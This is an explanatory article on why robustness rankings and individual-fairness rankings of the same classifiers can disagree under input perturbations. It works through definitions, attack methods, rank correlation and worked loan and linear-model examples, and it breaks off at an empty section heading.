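# Why robustness rankings and fairness rankings of the same models can disagree under perturbation

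## What is being ranked: adversarial robustness and individual fairness

Adversarial robustness and individual fairness are properties of classifiers, the machine-learning models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A classifier is adversarially robust if small changes to an input cannot make it give a wrong answer. It is individually fair if it treats people alike when they are alike in everything that matters for the decision. Researchers test both properties by making small changes to inputs and checking for failures. They rank models by the results of each test, and the two rankings can differ.

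Suppose a 34-year-old woman who works 40 hours a week applies for a loan that she would repay. The bank's model gives her a score of 0.56 and approves her because the cut-off is 0.50. Her *counterpart* is a copy of her record with only the gender changed. He scores 0.53, and the model approves him too.

If a clerk enters the working hours as 39 instead of 40, the woman's score falls to 0.47 and the man's to 0.45. The model now gives both the same answer, but it wrongly refuses the woman, who would repay. If the clerk instead writes "vehicle" where the form said "car", the scores become 0.54 and 0.49. The model still answers correctly for the woman but refuses the man, who has the same record, so checking only her answer would not reveal the problem. Both edits are *perturbations*, small changes to an input that should not change the correct answer.

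### Robustness as a worst case

Most small slips in a loan record do no harm, and a model that survives a thousand random ones may still fail on the right one. Robustness research therefore looks at the worst perturbation available. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a maximum:

worst-case loss at x = max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

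Here f is the model, x the input, y its true label and δ a perturbation. S is the set of perturbations the tester allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the true label.

A model's robustness score depends heavily on S, the set of allowed perturbations. For images, researchers commonly let each pixel change by at most a small amount ε. For a loan record, S might allow one step up or down in each category, and for text it might allow synonyms. A model can withstand the perturbations in one set and fail badly on those in another, so two robustness scores are comparable only if the testers used the same S.

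Researchers usually cannot compute the maximum for a large network, so they use attacks to search for it. Mądry and colleagues warn that one can never be certain a given attack has found the worst case. So although a successful attack proves a weakness, an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was poor.

### Similar people, similar predictions

The standard definition of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They require that any two people who are similar for the task at hand get similar outcomes, and they state this as a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast outcomes may change as people become less alike:

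D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

In this formula, x and y are two people (y is no longer a label). Mx and My are the probabilities the classifier assigns to the possible outcomes for each person, D measures how far apart those probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. With two outcomes and the simplest choice of D, the left side is the difference between their chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 0.80 chance, the other's chance must be between 0.70 and 0.90. Applicants who are 0 apart must have equal chances, while those who are 1 apart can have any chances.

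The hard part is choosing d, the metric for how similar two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it.

Most testing work avoids the problem by putting a person and a counterpart at distance 0 and placing no constraint on other pairs. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines a discriminatory pair as two records that differ in at least one protected attribute, such as race or gender, agree on all other attributes, and get different labels.

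This shortcut is easy to apply, but it has a known flaw. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that other features can act as surrogates for the protected one. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) rejects the same notion of similarity as too permissive, because a zip code can correlate highly with ethnicity. If the bank deletes the gender column before training, the model receives identical inputs for a person and their counterpart, so it must return identical predictions, whatever identical edits anyone makes to both records. The model passes the test perfectly but can still penalise women through, say, part-time hours.

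### From a property to an attack rate

To score each model for ranking, testers attack every input in a test set and count the successes. The *robustness attack rate* is the share of inputs for which an attack finds a perturbation that makes the prediction wrong. The *fairness attack rate* is the share for which an attack finds a perturbation under which a person and a counterpart get different predictions. If an attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 inputs, the attack rate is 0.30 and the *resistance rate*, one minus the attack rate, is 0.70. Because attacks miss some failures, the measured attack rate is a lower bound on the model's real failure rate.

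Robustness attacks and fairness attacks maximize different quantities. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) combine the two quantities in a single objective in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, as a step toward a joint requirement they call robust individual fairness. A robustness attack maximizes the objective's robustness term, which is the loss between a prediction and the true label. A fairness attack maximizes its fairness term, which is the gap between the two predictions for a pair, for example the distance between their probability vectors.

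Both failure rates depend on which cases are included. A model gets some inputs wrong before anyone perturbs them, so *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) splits robust error into ordinary error and the additional error that perturbation causes. A tester who drops the already-wrong inputs will report a lower attack rate than one who keeps them. For fairness, five age bands, five racial categories and two genders give each person 49 counterparts, and a different prediction for any one of them counts as a failure. Adding a sensitive attribute can therefore raise the true rate of fairness failures but never lower it.

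Four attacks recur in the comparisons, each built for one purpose.

The *fast gradient sign method* is the oldest of these attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then shift every input feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Each shift is tiny, but the effects add up across many pixels. On altered images of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible attack, so withstanding it is only weak evidence that a model is robust.

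Words cannot be changed by a numerical amount ε, so *TextFooler*, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), replaces them with near-synonyms. It first deletes each word in turn to see which ones the prediction depends on, then replaces the most important ones until the predicted label differs from the true one. It needs only the model's outputs. On a set of movie reviews, it cut the accuracy of the language model BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six.

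The *Adversarial Discrimination Finder* (ADF), by Zhang and colleagues, pairs a record with the counterpart whose output differs most from its own. It computes gradients for both records and applies the same change to both until the model gives them different labels. A second, local phase then searches nearby for more such pairs.

Unlike ADF, *MAFT* (Model-Agnostic Fairness Testing; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does not need access to the model's internals. It estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and dividing the change in output probability by the change in the feature, then uses that estimate in a two-phase search similar to ADF's. In the paper's tests on seven datasets, MAFT found about as many discriminatory records as the best method that uses the true gradients.

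In practice, the changes may not all be small. In a worked example from Zhang and colleagues, a model predicts from 13 census attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000. It initially gives the same label to a record and to its counterpart of the other gender. After one round of the search it gives them different labels, but by then five attributes have changed. Weekly hours went from 40 to 41, which is harmless, but native country went from "missing" to the last country on the list, which is harder to call small. Li and colleagues object to fairness attacks because the altered records may drift so far that the true answer changes.

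The drift matters less when fairness is measured alone, because a man and a woman who share the new record should get the same label, whoever it describes. It becomes a problem when the fairness result is compared with a robustness score, which assumes that the true label did not change.

A fairness attack needs no true label, unlike a robustness attack, which needs one to determine whether it succeeded. Wang and colleagues take even the sign of their gradient from the model's own output. ADF uses the true label in the gradient that steers its search, but its success check compares only the two predictions. Testers can therefore run fairness tests on unlabelled records, including invented ones, but the resulting attack rate doesn't directly measure accuracy.

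### Two other meanings of fairness

*Group fairness* asks for equal rates across groups. Its simplest form is statistical parity, which requires the people approved to have the same demographic make-up as the population. A bank could approve 30% of men and 30% of women, but pick the most creditworthy men and draw the women by lot. The rates would be equal, but a strong female applicant could be rejected while an equally strong man is approved. Dwork and colleagues use cases like this to argue that parity is not enough by itself. They also prove that individual fairness implies parity between two groups only when the groups are close together, as measured by d.

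*Class-wise fairness* is even further away, although robustness papers often call it simply "fairness". The classes are the labels that the model predicts, which need not correspond to groups of people. Xu and colleagues ask that a model be equally robust for every label. They found that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, leaves wide gaps between labels. One adversarially trained image model had 67% accuracy under attack on automobiles but only 17% on cats. Without an attack, its accuracy was 93% on automobiles and 65% on cats, so 35 of the 83 percentage points of error on cats were present without any perturbation.

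In the loan example, the classes would be "will repay" and "will default". Class-wise fairness would mean that the model is equally hard to fool about both, and it would not depend on gender. A result about class-wise fairness is therefore not evidence about individual fairness, even if a paper's title suggests otherwise.

### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on how far two rankings agree. For n models it is

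ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is now the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Four invented models show how it works:

| Model | Robustness attack rate | Place | Fairness attack rate | Place | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 0.31 | 2 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
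| C | 0.35 | 3 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.58 | 4 | 0.12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The formula doesn't account for the size of the gaps between the models' scores. If B's fairness attack rate had been 0.06 instead of 0.04, B and C would have swapped places and ρ would have dropped to 0.2.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) report a correlation of 1.000 between their robustness scores and a public leaderboard for five image models. The correlation was 0.900 before they tuned a setting, and the entire difference comes from one swap between two adjacent models whose scores were 0.444 and 0.446. They say that more models would strengthen the finding.

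The published comparisons of robustness with individual fairness cover only four and seven models. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly and the same chance of being exact opposites. Even the most extreme result possible therefore occurs by chance about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. With seven models, ρ has to reach roughly 0.79 in either direction to be significant at that threshold, and an observed correlation of zero is compatible, on a standard approximation, with a true value anywhere between about −0.75 and 0.75.

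That limits how far the findings generalise to other models. A small comparison can still show that these particular models rank differently on robustness and fairness, provided the attack rates are accurate, and one solid case is enough to refute the claim that the two rankings always match.

Comparing more models helps only if the measure of inequality is right. Shah and colleagues also scored 17 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and concluded that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. Their published figures support this when the gap is the best class's score minus the worst's (ρ = 0.90 between robustness and the gap). But models with higher scores have more room for a gap. The same figures include a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the model's average score. By that measure, more robust models tend to be more equal across classes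 (ρ = −0.81).

The claim that robustness and individual fairness can rank the same models differently, and for a real reason, rests on four premises:

1. The two properties are logically separate, so that neither guarantees the other.
2. There is a mechanism by which one perturbation can break one property and spare the other.
3. Real models, and not only imaginable ones, come out in different orders.
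4. The difference in order is more than an effect of how people measured it.

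## Why neither property guarantees the other

After perturbing a person's record and their counterpart's, a tester can check whether the person's prediction is right and whether the two predictions match. That gives four possible outcomes:

| | Same prediction as the counterpart | Different prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Person's prediction is right** | right and same ("true fair") | right but different ("true biased") |
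| **Person's prediction is wrong** | wrong but same ("false fair") | wrong and different ("false biased") |

*Accurate Fairness* by Li, Wu and Su (2022) introduced the names in brackets for unperturbed records, and *RobustFair* by Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended them to perturbed ones. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the three failures "robust biased" (right but different), "unrobust fair" (wrong but same) and "unrobust biased" (wrong and different). "Biased" here means only that the predictions differ, whatever the cause.

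In the loan example, changing 40 hours to 39 gave a "wrong but same" result. Replacing "car" with "vehicle" gave "right but different" when the tester started from the woman's record, but would have given "wrong and different" if the tester had started from the man's.

A single pair can produce all four outcomes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, gave a language model a written description of a 16-year-old and asked about her employment. Her counterpart differed only in race. The table shows the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, with a cut-off of 0.5:

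| Edits to both descriptions | Person | Counterpart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 0.895 | right and same |
| "Grade 10" becomes "Grade degree", and an unknown-word marker replaces the age | 0.581 | 0.476 | right but different |
| "Grade 10" becomes "Grade degree", and an unknown-word marker replaces "years" | 0.447 | 0.510 | wrong and different |
| "Grade 10" becomes "Grade degree", the marker replaces the age, and "highschool" replaces "years" | 0.452 | 0.388 | wrong but same |

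A clerk is unlikely to write "grade degree" by mistake, and removing the age from a description may change the correct answer. The example is therefore better as an illustration of the four outcomes than as a measure of a real danger.

### How the two rates overlap

Suppose the tester makes one perturbed copy of each pair and reads both failure rates from those copies. Then:

robustness failure rate = wrong but same + wrong and different

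fairness failure rate = right but different + wrong and different

The "wrong and different" pairs count towards both rates, so a model with many of them tends to do badly in both rankings. The other two failures each count towards only one rate, and they can push the rankings apart. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 pairs:

| Model | Right and same | Right but different | Wrong but same | Wrong and different | Robustness failure rate | Fairness failure rate |
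|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 2 | 37 | 3 | 40% | 5% |
| B | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10% | 20% |

Model B gives a quarter as many wrong answers as model A but treats four times as many pairs unequally. Most of A's errors are "wrong but same", which a fairness test doesn't count, and half of B's unequal pairs are "right but different", which a robustness test doesn't count.

Real test results show the same split. Li and colleagues' 2024 paper reports all four outcomes for one unperturbed test set. The model got 15.63% of the answers wrong and treated 4.71% of the pairs unequally, but only 1.90% of cases had both problems. The researchers then tested the same model after replacing some of the test items with adversarial ones. One set of replacements added "right but different" cases, which raised accuracy from 84.37% to 99.98% but cut the share of equally treated pairs from 95.29% to 83.69%.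 Another set added "wrong but same" cases, and accuracy fell to 67.85% while equal treatment rose to 97.07%.

Neither a model's error rate nor its fairness failure rate limits the other. A model that gets 40% of its answers wrong could have a fairness failure rate of 0%, if every counterpart gets the same answer as the person, or 100%, if every counterpart gets the opposite answer.

Knowing both rates narrows down the joint attack rate, the share of records with at least one of the two failures. The joint rate is the sum of the two rates minus the "wrong and different" share, so it lies between the larger rate and the sum. The range is 40% to 45% for A (the actual rate is 42%) and 20% to 30% for B (the actual rate is 20%). A tester can therefore tell that B has fewer failing records than A without knowing how many records have both failures.

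Some summary scores hide the overlap. *Accurate Fairness* proposes a fair-F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of right predictions that are also fair, and the share of fair predictions that are also right. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.94. But the formula simplifies to

fair-F1 = 2 × (right and same) / (2 × (right and same) + right but different + wrong but same)

and "wrong and different" has dropped out. A model with 50 pairs right and same and 50 wrong and different would get a perfect score of 1, although half of its pairs fail in both ways.

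Published attack rates don't follow these sums exactly, because an attack can try many perturbations on the same record and produce several kinds of failure. Averaged over the seven models in the 2024 paper, the attack made 15.55% of records "wrong but same" and 18.88% "wrong and different". Those shares add up to 34.43%, but the robustness attack rate is 31.56%, because some records appear in both groups.

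### Models that pass one test and fail the other

Dwork and colleagues note that giving everyone the same outcome always satisfies their fairness condition. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant treats every pair of applicants alike. If 70% of applicants would repay, this constant classifier meets the condition but is wrong 70% of the time.

A method meant to make a model fairer can turn it into a constant classifier. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) uses randomized smoothing to make models fairer. This method adds random noise to an input many times and records how often the model gives each answer. More noise brings the outputs for different people closer together. If the noise is spread evenly over all possible inputs, everyone gets the same output, and the model is fair under any metric but of little use for classification.

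Whether the constant classifier also counts as robust depends on the definition. *FairQuant* (2024) calls a model robust at an input if every nearby input gets the same prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. By that standard, the constant classifier is perfectly robust. It also gets a perfect score if the tester drops the records that the model got wrong before any perturbation. So it shows that a fair model can be wrong, but not that its predictions can change under perturbation.

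A model can pass a fairness test without being robust. Suppose a bank ignores gender and approves anyone who works at least 40 hours a week. This rule passes any fairness test that takes two records differing only in gender and makes the same edits to both, because it always gives them the same decision. But if someone works exactly 40 hours and the record mistakenly shows 39, the bank refuses them.

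Suppose a bank's model approves every woman and refuses every man. Changing an applicant's hours, job or income never changes the decision, so the model is perfectly stable, but it treats every pair of applicants who differ only in gender unequally. It can also be perfectly accurate on a dataset in which all the women repaid and none of the men did. On that dataset, its robustness failure rate would be 0% and its fairness failure rate 100%, provided that the robustness test doesn't change gender.

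### Similar formulas, different comparisons

The formal definitions of robustness and individual fairness look almost identical. In Castiglione and colleagues' definitions, robustness at an input x requires that any input within a distance ε of x gets an output within δ of the output for x, and individual fairness requires that any two people within ε of each other get outputs within δ of each other. But Castiglione and colleagues treat the two as different tests, using robustness tests to find vulnerability to anomalous inputs and fairness tests to find sensitivity to protected attributes.

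Fairness and robustness tests differ largely in how they measure distance. A fairness test treats a woman and an otherwise identical man as being at distance 0. In a robustness test, switching the gender column from 0 to 1 may be a far larger change than the test allows, in which case the test never compares the two.

The tests also differ in how many inputs they cover. *Fairify* (2022) notes that a robustness check searches only the neighbourhood of one input, whereas individual fairness needs a guarantee for the whole model. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes fairness verification as checking a *global* robustness property. Yeom and Fredrikson had to prove a new result when they applied smoothing, a technique from robustness research, to fairness. The existing theorem guaranteed stability up to a distance that varied from input to input, but fairness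 imposes the same limit everywhere.

When robustness is defined globally, as fairness is, the two properties have nearly the same formula. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) checks global robustness and global fairness with one technique, since both are conditions on pairs of inputs. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), global robustness is global fairness with an empty list of sensitive attributes. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) treats adversarial robustness and individual fairness as names that different applications give to the same kind of requirement.

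These shared formulas compare one output with another without using the true label, but the robustness attack rate depends on that label. A model that gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same wrong answer satisfies the formulas but has a high attack rate.

### When robustness does imply fairness

Robustness implies fairness if the allowed perturbations include changing the woman's gender, alone or together with any other allowed edit. A model that is right under every allowed perturbation must then be right about her, her counterpart, and every edited version of either. Since she and her counterpart have the same true label, the model's predictions for them always match.

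Whether a test includes the counterpart, meaning the same individual with a different sensitive attribute, can depend on how that attribute is coded. If the tester may move each category one step up or down, one step reaches the counterpart when gender has two values, but only the neighbouring categories when race has five. The 2024 definition by Li and colleagues allows perturbations of sensitive attributes, but their attack edits only the non-sensitive ones.

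Enlarging the perturbation set until it contains the counterpart rarely works. *FairQuant* considers enlarging it to cover every possible input. A robust model would then have to give everyone the same answer, as the constant classifier does. The paper's experiments with a leading robustness verifier confirmed that this approach almost never works.

Adding only the inputs that matter is more practical. In *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023) start from a causal model of how a sensitive attribute influences other features. They use it to build a person's "twins". Unlike counterparts, which differ from the person only in the sensitive attribute, twins also differ in the features it influences, such as working hours. The perturbation set contains a small neighbourhood around the original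 person and around each twin. They show that fairness over this whole set implies both equal treatment of twins and robustness to small changes, but that neither of these implies fairness over the whole set. Robustness here means that the prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct.

In one experiment, a network trained in the ordinary way on census income records gave 18% of people a different prediction from a twin's. For 4%, a small change to their own record changed the prediction. The combined test found failures for 21% of people, most of which a robustness test alone would have missed.

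Ehyaei and colleagues also show that when both the model and the causal relations are linear, the people whom the model treats differently from their twins form a band along the decision boundary. The band is wider the more the sensitive attribute shifts the score. People whose prediction a small perturbation can change also lie close to that boundary. A model that places many people near its cut-off therefore exposes them to both kinds of failure, which is one reason to expect some agreement between robustness and fairness rankings.

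### Robust individual fairness

*Robust individual fairness* (RIF) builds both requirements into one definition. In the 2026 version by Li, Xue and colleagues, a model satisfies RIF at a person v with tolerance ε if, under every allowed perturbation,

D(y, f(u)) ≤ ε for the perturbed person and every perturbed counterpart u

Here y is the person's true label, f(u) is the model's prediction, and D is a distance between predictions. The predictions for everyone in the group have to be close to the same true label.

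By the paper's theorem, RIF with tolerance ε implies robustness within ε and a gap of at most 2ε between p, the prediction for the perturbed person, and q, the prediction for any perturbed counterpart.

1. The definition covers the person, so D(y, p) ≤ ε. That is robustness within ε.
2. It also covers the counterpart, so D(y, q) ≤ ε.
3. By the triangle inequality, going from p to q directly is no longer than going through y: D(p, q) ≤ D(p, y) + D(y, q).
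4. D is symmetric, so D(p, y) = D(y, p). Both terms on the right are therefore at most ε, and D(p, q) ≤ 2ε.

The converse holds only with a looser tolerance. Suppose ε = 0.1 and D is the difference between two probabilities. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9 for the person and 0.7 for the counterpart, it is robust within 0.1, and the gap between the two predictions is 0.2, or 2ε. But the counterpart's prediction is 0.3 away from the truth, so the model fails RIF at 0.1. In general, robustness within ε and a gap within 2ε guarantee RIF only within 3ε.

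The tolerance ε also has to be small enough to determine the label. With two outcomes and a cut-off of 0.5, any ε below 0.5 ensures that everyone in the group gets the correct label. With ε = 0.55, the model could give the true label a probability of 0.55 for the person and 0.45 for the counterpart. That would satisfy RIF but give the two people different labels.

The 2024 version limits the error for each counterpart to a constant K times the counterpart's distance from the person. This is harder to satisfy than a fixed tolerance ε, because the person is at distance 0 from themselves, so their own prediction has to match the true label exactly. A model that outputs probabilities would have to give the true label a probability of exactly 1. If the tester also puts counterparts at distance 0, as most testing work does, the predictions for them have to be exact too.

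The proof requires D to be a true distance, but the 2026 paper's own example of D is cross-entropy, a common training loss that does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the model gives both people a probability of 0.9 for the true label. The cross-entropy between the label and each prediction is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so RIF holds with ε = 0.105 and the theorem promises a gap of at most 0.21. But the cross-entropy between the two predictions is

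−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325

So the theorem fails for two identical predictions.

The problem is easily fixed by using total variation, as Dwork and colleagues do. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability vectors. It is a true distance, and in this example it correctly gives a gap of 0. It also tightens the theorem's bound on the gap from 2ε to ε when both predictions give the true label a probability of at least 1 − ε. The flaw doesn't affect the published attack rates, because those count right, wrong and unequal labels and do not rely on the theorem.

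### Why a flipped label usually exposes an unequal pair

Each of the four outcomes describes a single perturbation, but an attack can search through many, so it may find the unequal result that often lies close to a "wrong but same" one. The argument for this is short, though the papers above do not make it.

Suppose a model correctly classifies both a person and their counterpart, and its score changes continuously with the input. A robustness attack finds a perturbation that flips the person's label. If the same perturbation is applied to both records and scaled up gradually from zero to full size, the person's score must cross the cut-off at some point. Unless the counterpart's score crosses at the same point, there is a range of perturbation sizes at which only one label has flipped. A fairness attack that uses a perturbation in that range succeeds, and the perturbation is no larger than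 the original one.

The loan example shows this. At 40 hours the woman scores 0.56 and the man 0.53, and at 39 hours they score 0.47 and 0.45. If the scores change evenly in between, at 39.5 hours she scores 0.515 and he scores 0.49. The bank would then approve her and refuse him, although it treats them alike at both 40 and 39 hours.

So for people whose own prediction starts out right, an ideal fairness attack should succeed at least as often as an ideal robustness attack, leaving aside pairs that flip at exactly the same point. The fairness attack also succeeds when only the counterpart can be flipped. Under these conditions, model A could not have attack rates of 40% for robustness and 5% for fairness. The rankings could still disagree. For example, one model might have rates of 40% and 42%, and another 10% and 50%.

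Several things can break the argument:

- **Discrete edits.** If the form accepts only whole hours, nobody can enter 39.5, and the pair goes straight from two approvals to two refusals. Text has the same problem because there is nothing halfway between "car" and "vehicle". An attacker can still apply several word changes one at a time. In the example of the 16-year-old, two edits split the pair and a third brought the labels back together. But there may be no step at which only one label has flipped.
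- **Unequal budgets.** The fairness attack must be able to use the same perturbations as the robustness attack, and every smaller version of them. If it can change fewer features or take fewer steps, the unequal stretch may be out of its reach.
- **A stricter measure of unfairness.** At 39.5 hours the labels differ, but the scores are only 0.025 apart. A tester who counts a pair as unfair only when the gap exceeds, say, 0.2 would not record a failure.
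- **Pairs that flip together.** A model that never uses the sensitive attribute gives both people the same score throughout, so they always cross the cut-off at the same point.
- **Errors that were there from the start.** If the model is already wrong about both people, the robustness test can record a failure without any label flipping. The constant classifier fails in this way.

Real attacks are not ideal either, and a search can easily miss a narrow unequal stretch. In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues measured robustness with the fast gradient sign method and fairness with ADF. The robustness attack rate was higher for all seven models, the opposite of what the argument implies. Either some of the argument's conditions do not hold for these models and datasets, or ADF missed many unequal pairs.

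## How one perturbation moves two similar people by different amounts

In the loan example, writing "vehicle" instead of "car" lowered the woman's score by 0.02 and the man's by 0.04. His score fell to 0.49, and the bank rejected him. If it had fallen by only 0.02, it would have been 0.51, and the bank would have approved him.

Cutting the recorded hours also leads to different decisions for the pair, but for another reason. His score falls more slowly than hers, by 0.08 per hour against 0.09, but it starts closer to the cut-off and so reaches it first. One perturbation can therefore separate two similar people either because their scores move by different amounts or because they start at different distances from the cut-off.

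### Measuring the movement

*The Double-Edged Sword of Input Perturbations to Robust Accurate Fairness* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's gradients to estimate how much a perturbation changes the loss for a person and, separately, for a counterpart. Each estimate multiplies the slope of the loss for each feature by the size of the change in that feature, then adds up the results. Because the slopes can differ between the two people, the same perturbation can change their losses by different amounts.

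A later version of the paper, the one with the 16-year-old, splits the effect into a size and a direction:

perturbation impact index = |f(v + δ) − f(v)| / ‖δ‖

perturbation impact direction = sign of f(v + δ) − f(v)

Here v is a record, δ is an edit, ‖δ‖ is its size, and f(v) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the edit removes one hour, the woman's index is 0.09 per hour and the man's is 0.08, and both directions are negative.

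The condition for a flipped decision follows from these definitions. With a cut-off of 0.5, a correct prediction has a margin of f(v) − 0.5. Each edit in a series adds its direction times its index times its size, with the index measured on the record as the previous edits left it. The decision flips once the accumulated fall exceeds the margin. If the index stays constant, the perturbation needed is

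tolerance = margin / index

The woman's tolerance is 0.06 / 0.09, or about 0.67 hours, and the man's is 0.03 / 0.08, or about 0.38 hours. A cut of half an hour exceeded only the man's tolerance, so it changed his prediction but not hers.

Li and colleagues find that counterparts usually move in the same direction but have sharply different indices, so one of them crosses the cut-off first. Their original attack also allowed for counterparts moving in opposite directions. It sorted features by whether the two slopes had the same sign. If they did, it pushed the feature so that both losses rose, aiming for "wrong but same". For features whose slopes had opposite signs, a single push helped one person and hurt the other, which is the most direct way to produce an unequal pair. If counterparts usually move together, features of this second kind are the exception, and most unequal pairs arise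 because two scores fall towards the cut-off at different speeds.

Perturbations can also improve both scores. When Li and colleagues chose edits that lowered both losses, 58.4% of their adversarial records became "right and same".

### The 16-year-old again

The employment example, in which the girl's counterpart differs only in race, shows the flip condition at work. On the clean descriptions, her margin was 0.378 and her counterpart's was 0.395. All three perturbed versions turned "Grade 10" into "Grade degree", and the other edits varied:

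| Other edits | Girl (margin 0.378) | Counterpart (margin 0.395) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word marker for the age | falls 0.297 to 0.581 | falls 0.419 to 0.476 | right but different |
| Unknown-word marker for "years" | falls 0.431 to 0.447 | falls 0.385 to 0.510 | wrong and different |
| Unknown-word marker for the age, "highschool" for "years" | falls 0.426 to 0.452 | falls 0.507 to 0.388 | wrong but same |

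All six probabilities fell. In the first version, the counterpart's probability started further from the cut-off but still crossed it first, so it must have fallen more than the other person's.

The second version is weaker evidence because the girl's slightly lower starting probability would have split the pair even if both probabilities had fallen by the same amount. A drop of 0.385, like her counterpart's, would have left hers at 0.493.

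The third version is the first plus one more edit, which lowered the model's output by another 0.129 for the girl and only 0.088 for the counterpart. So the girl, who moved less under the earlier edits, moved more under the last one. The index describes how a particular record responds to a particular edit, and this example gives no reason to think the model is always more fragile for one race.

The example is only an illustration, because a reader would notice the unknown-word markers and because the perturbed versions don't quite match the original. The clean description gives the girl's age as 16, but some of the edits act on the phrase "17 years old".

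More generally, indices are hard to compare because many models turn a score into a probability with an S-shaped logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle. Lowering the underlying score by 1 reduces a probability of 0.60 to 0.36, but reduces 0.90 only to 0.77. The first person's index is almost twice the second's, even though the edit lowered both scores equally. In the girl's case, the difference remains after converting the probabilities back to the underlying scale (log-odds), where the first version's falls are 1.65 for her and 2.24 for her counterpart.

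The comparison also requires making the same edit to both people's records. In an example from the 2026 version of the paper, a Black woman's record lists her capital gain as "nil", while her American Indian counterpart's lists "no capital gain manifestation". The model answers correctly for the Black woman and wrongly for her counterpart. Race may have contributed to the error, but the stranger wording may have too.

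### Two linear models in opposite orders

A linear model makes it possible to work out both failure rates exactly. Its score is

score = w·x + b + u·a

where x holds the non-sensitive features, w their weights and b a constant. The sensitive attribute a is 0 for the person and 1 for the counterpart, so u is the change in score when only that attribute changes. Call the size of u the model's *reliance* on the attribute. The model approves anyone whose score is above zero.

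*Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) points out that a linear classifier of this kind gives each feature the same weight for every group. The same edit to x therefore shifts both people's scores equally, and they can receive different decisions only if their scores differed before the edit.

Linear A and Linear B are invented models. Everyone in the test set has a = 0, and both models classify everyone correctly before any perturbation. An attacker can shift a score by up to 1 in either direction.

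Linear A's scores are spread evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, and each person's counterpart scores 0.2 lower. The attacker can flip the decision for anyone scoring within 1 of zero, a range of length 2 out of 5, so the robustness failure rate is 40%. The attacker can give a pair different decisions by shifting their scores to opposite sides of zero, which is possible when the person's original score is between −1 and 1.2. That range has length 2.2, so the fairness failure rate is 44%.

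Linear B's scores are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and each person's counterpart scores 9 lower. The attacker can flip the decision for anyone scoring between −1 and 1, which is 10% of people, but can split a pair, so that the two receive different decisions, whenever the person scores between −1 and 10, which is 55% of pairs. Linear B therefore ranks better on robustness than on fairness.

For scores spread evenly over a range of length L, a largest possible shift c and a non-zero reliance g, the two rates are

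robustness failure rate = 2c / L

fairness failure rate = (2c + g) / L

provided that the range extends far enough on both sides of zero. Spreading the scores twice as widely halves both rates if c and g stay the same. Changing g affects only the second rate. Distance to the threshold thus drives both kinds of failure, while reliance on the sensitive attribute drives only unfairness.

The distance has to be measured in units of perturbation. Multiplying every weight by ten spreads the scores ten times as widely, but each edit also moves a score ten times as far, so the same edits still change the label. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) define a record's distance to the decision boundary as the largest perturbation size at which no perturbation changes its label. They use this distance to explain robustness, but the fairness they study is equal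 error rates across groups, so their results don't test the second formula.

The decision boundary also matters for fairness attacks. Zhang and colleagues designed the first phase of ADF to find pairs near the boundary that the model treats unequally. They explain the method with a toy network that is linear because it has no activation function. Raising one of its inputs by 1 changes an output by 0.45, whichever value the protected attribute has. The search therefore cannot widen the gap between the two people's outputs in this network, and can only move the pair to a point where the existing gap puts them on opposite sides of the boundary.

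### Why unequal movement still matters

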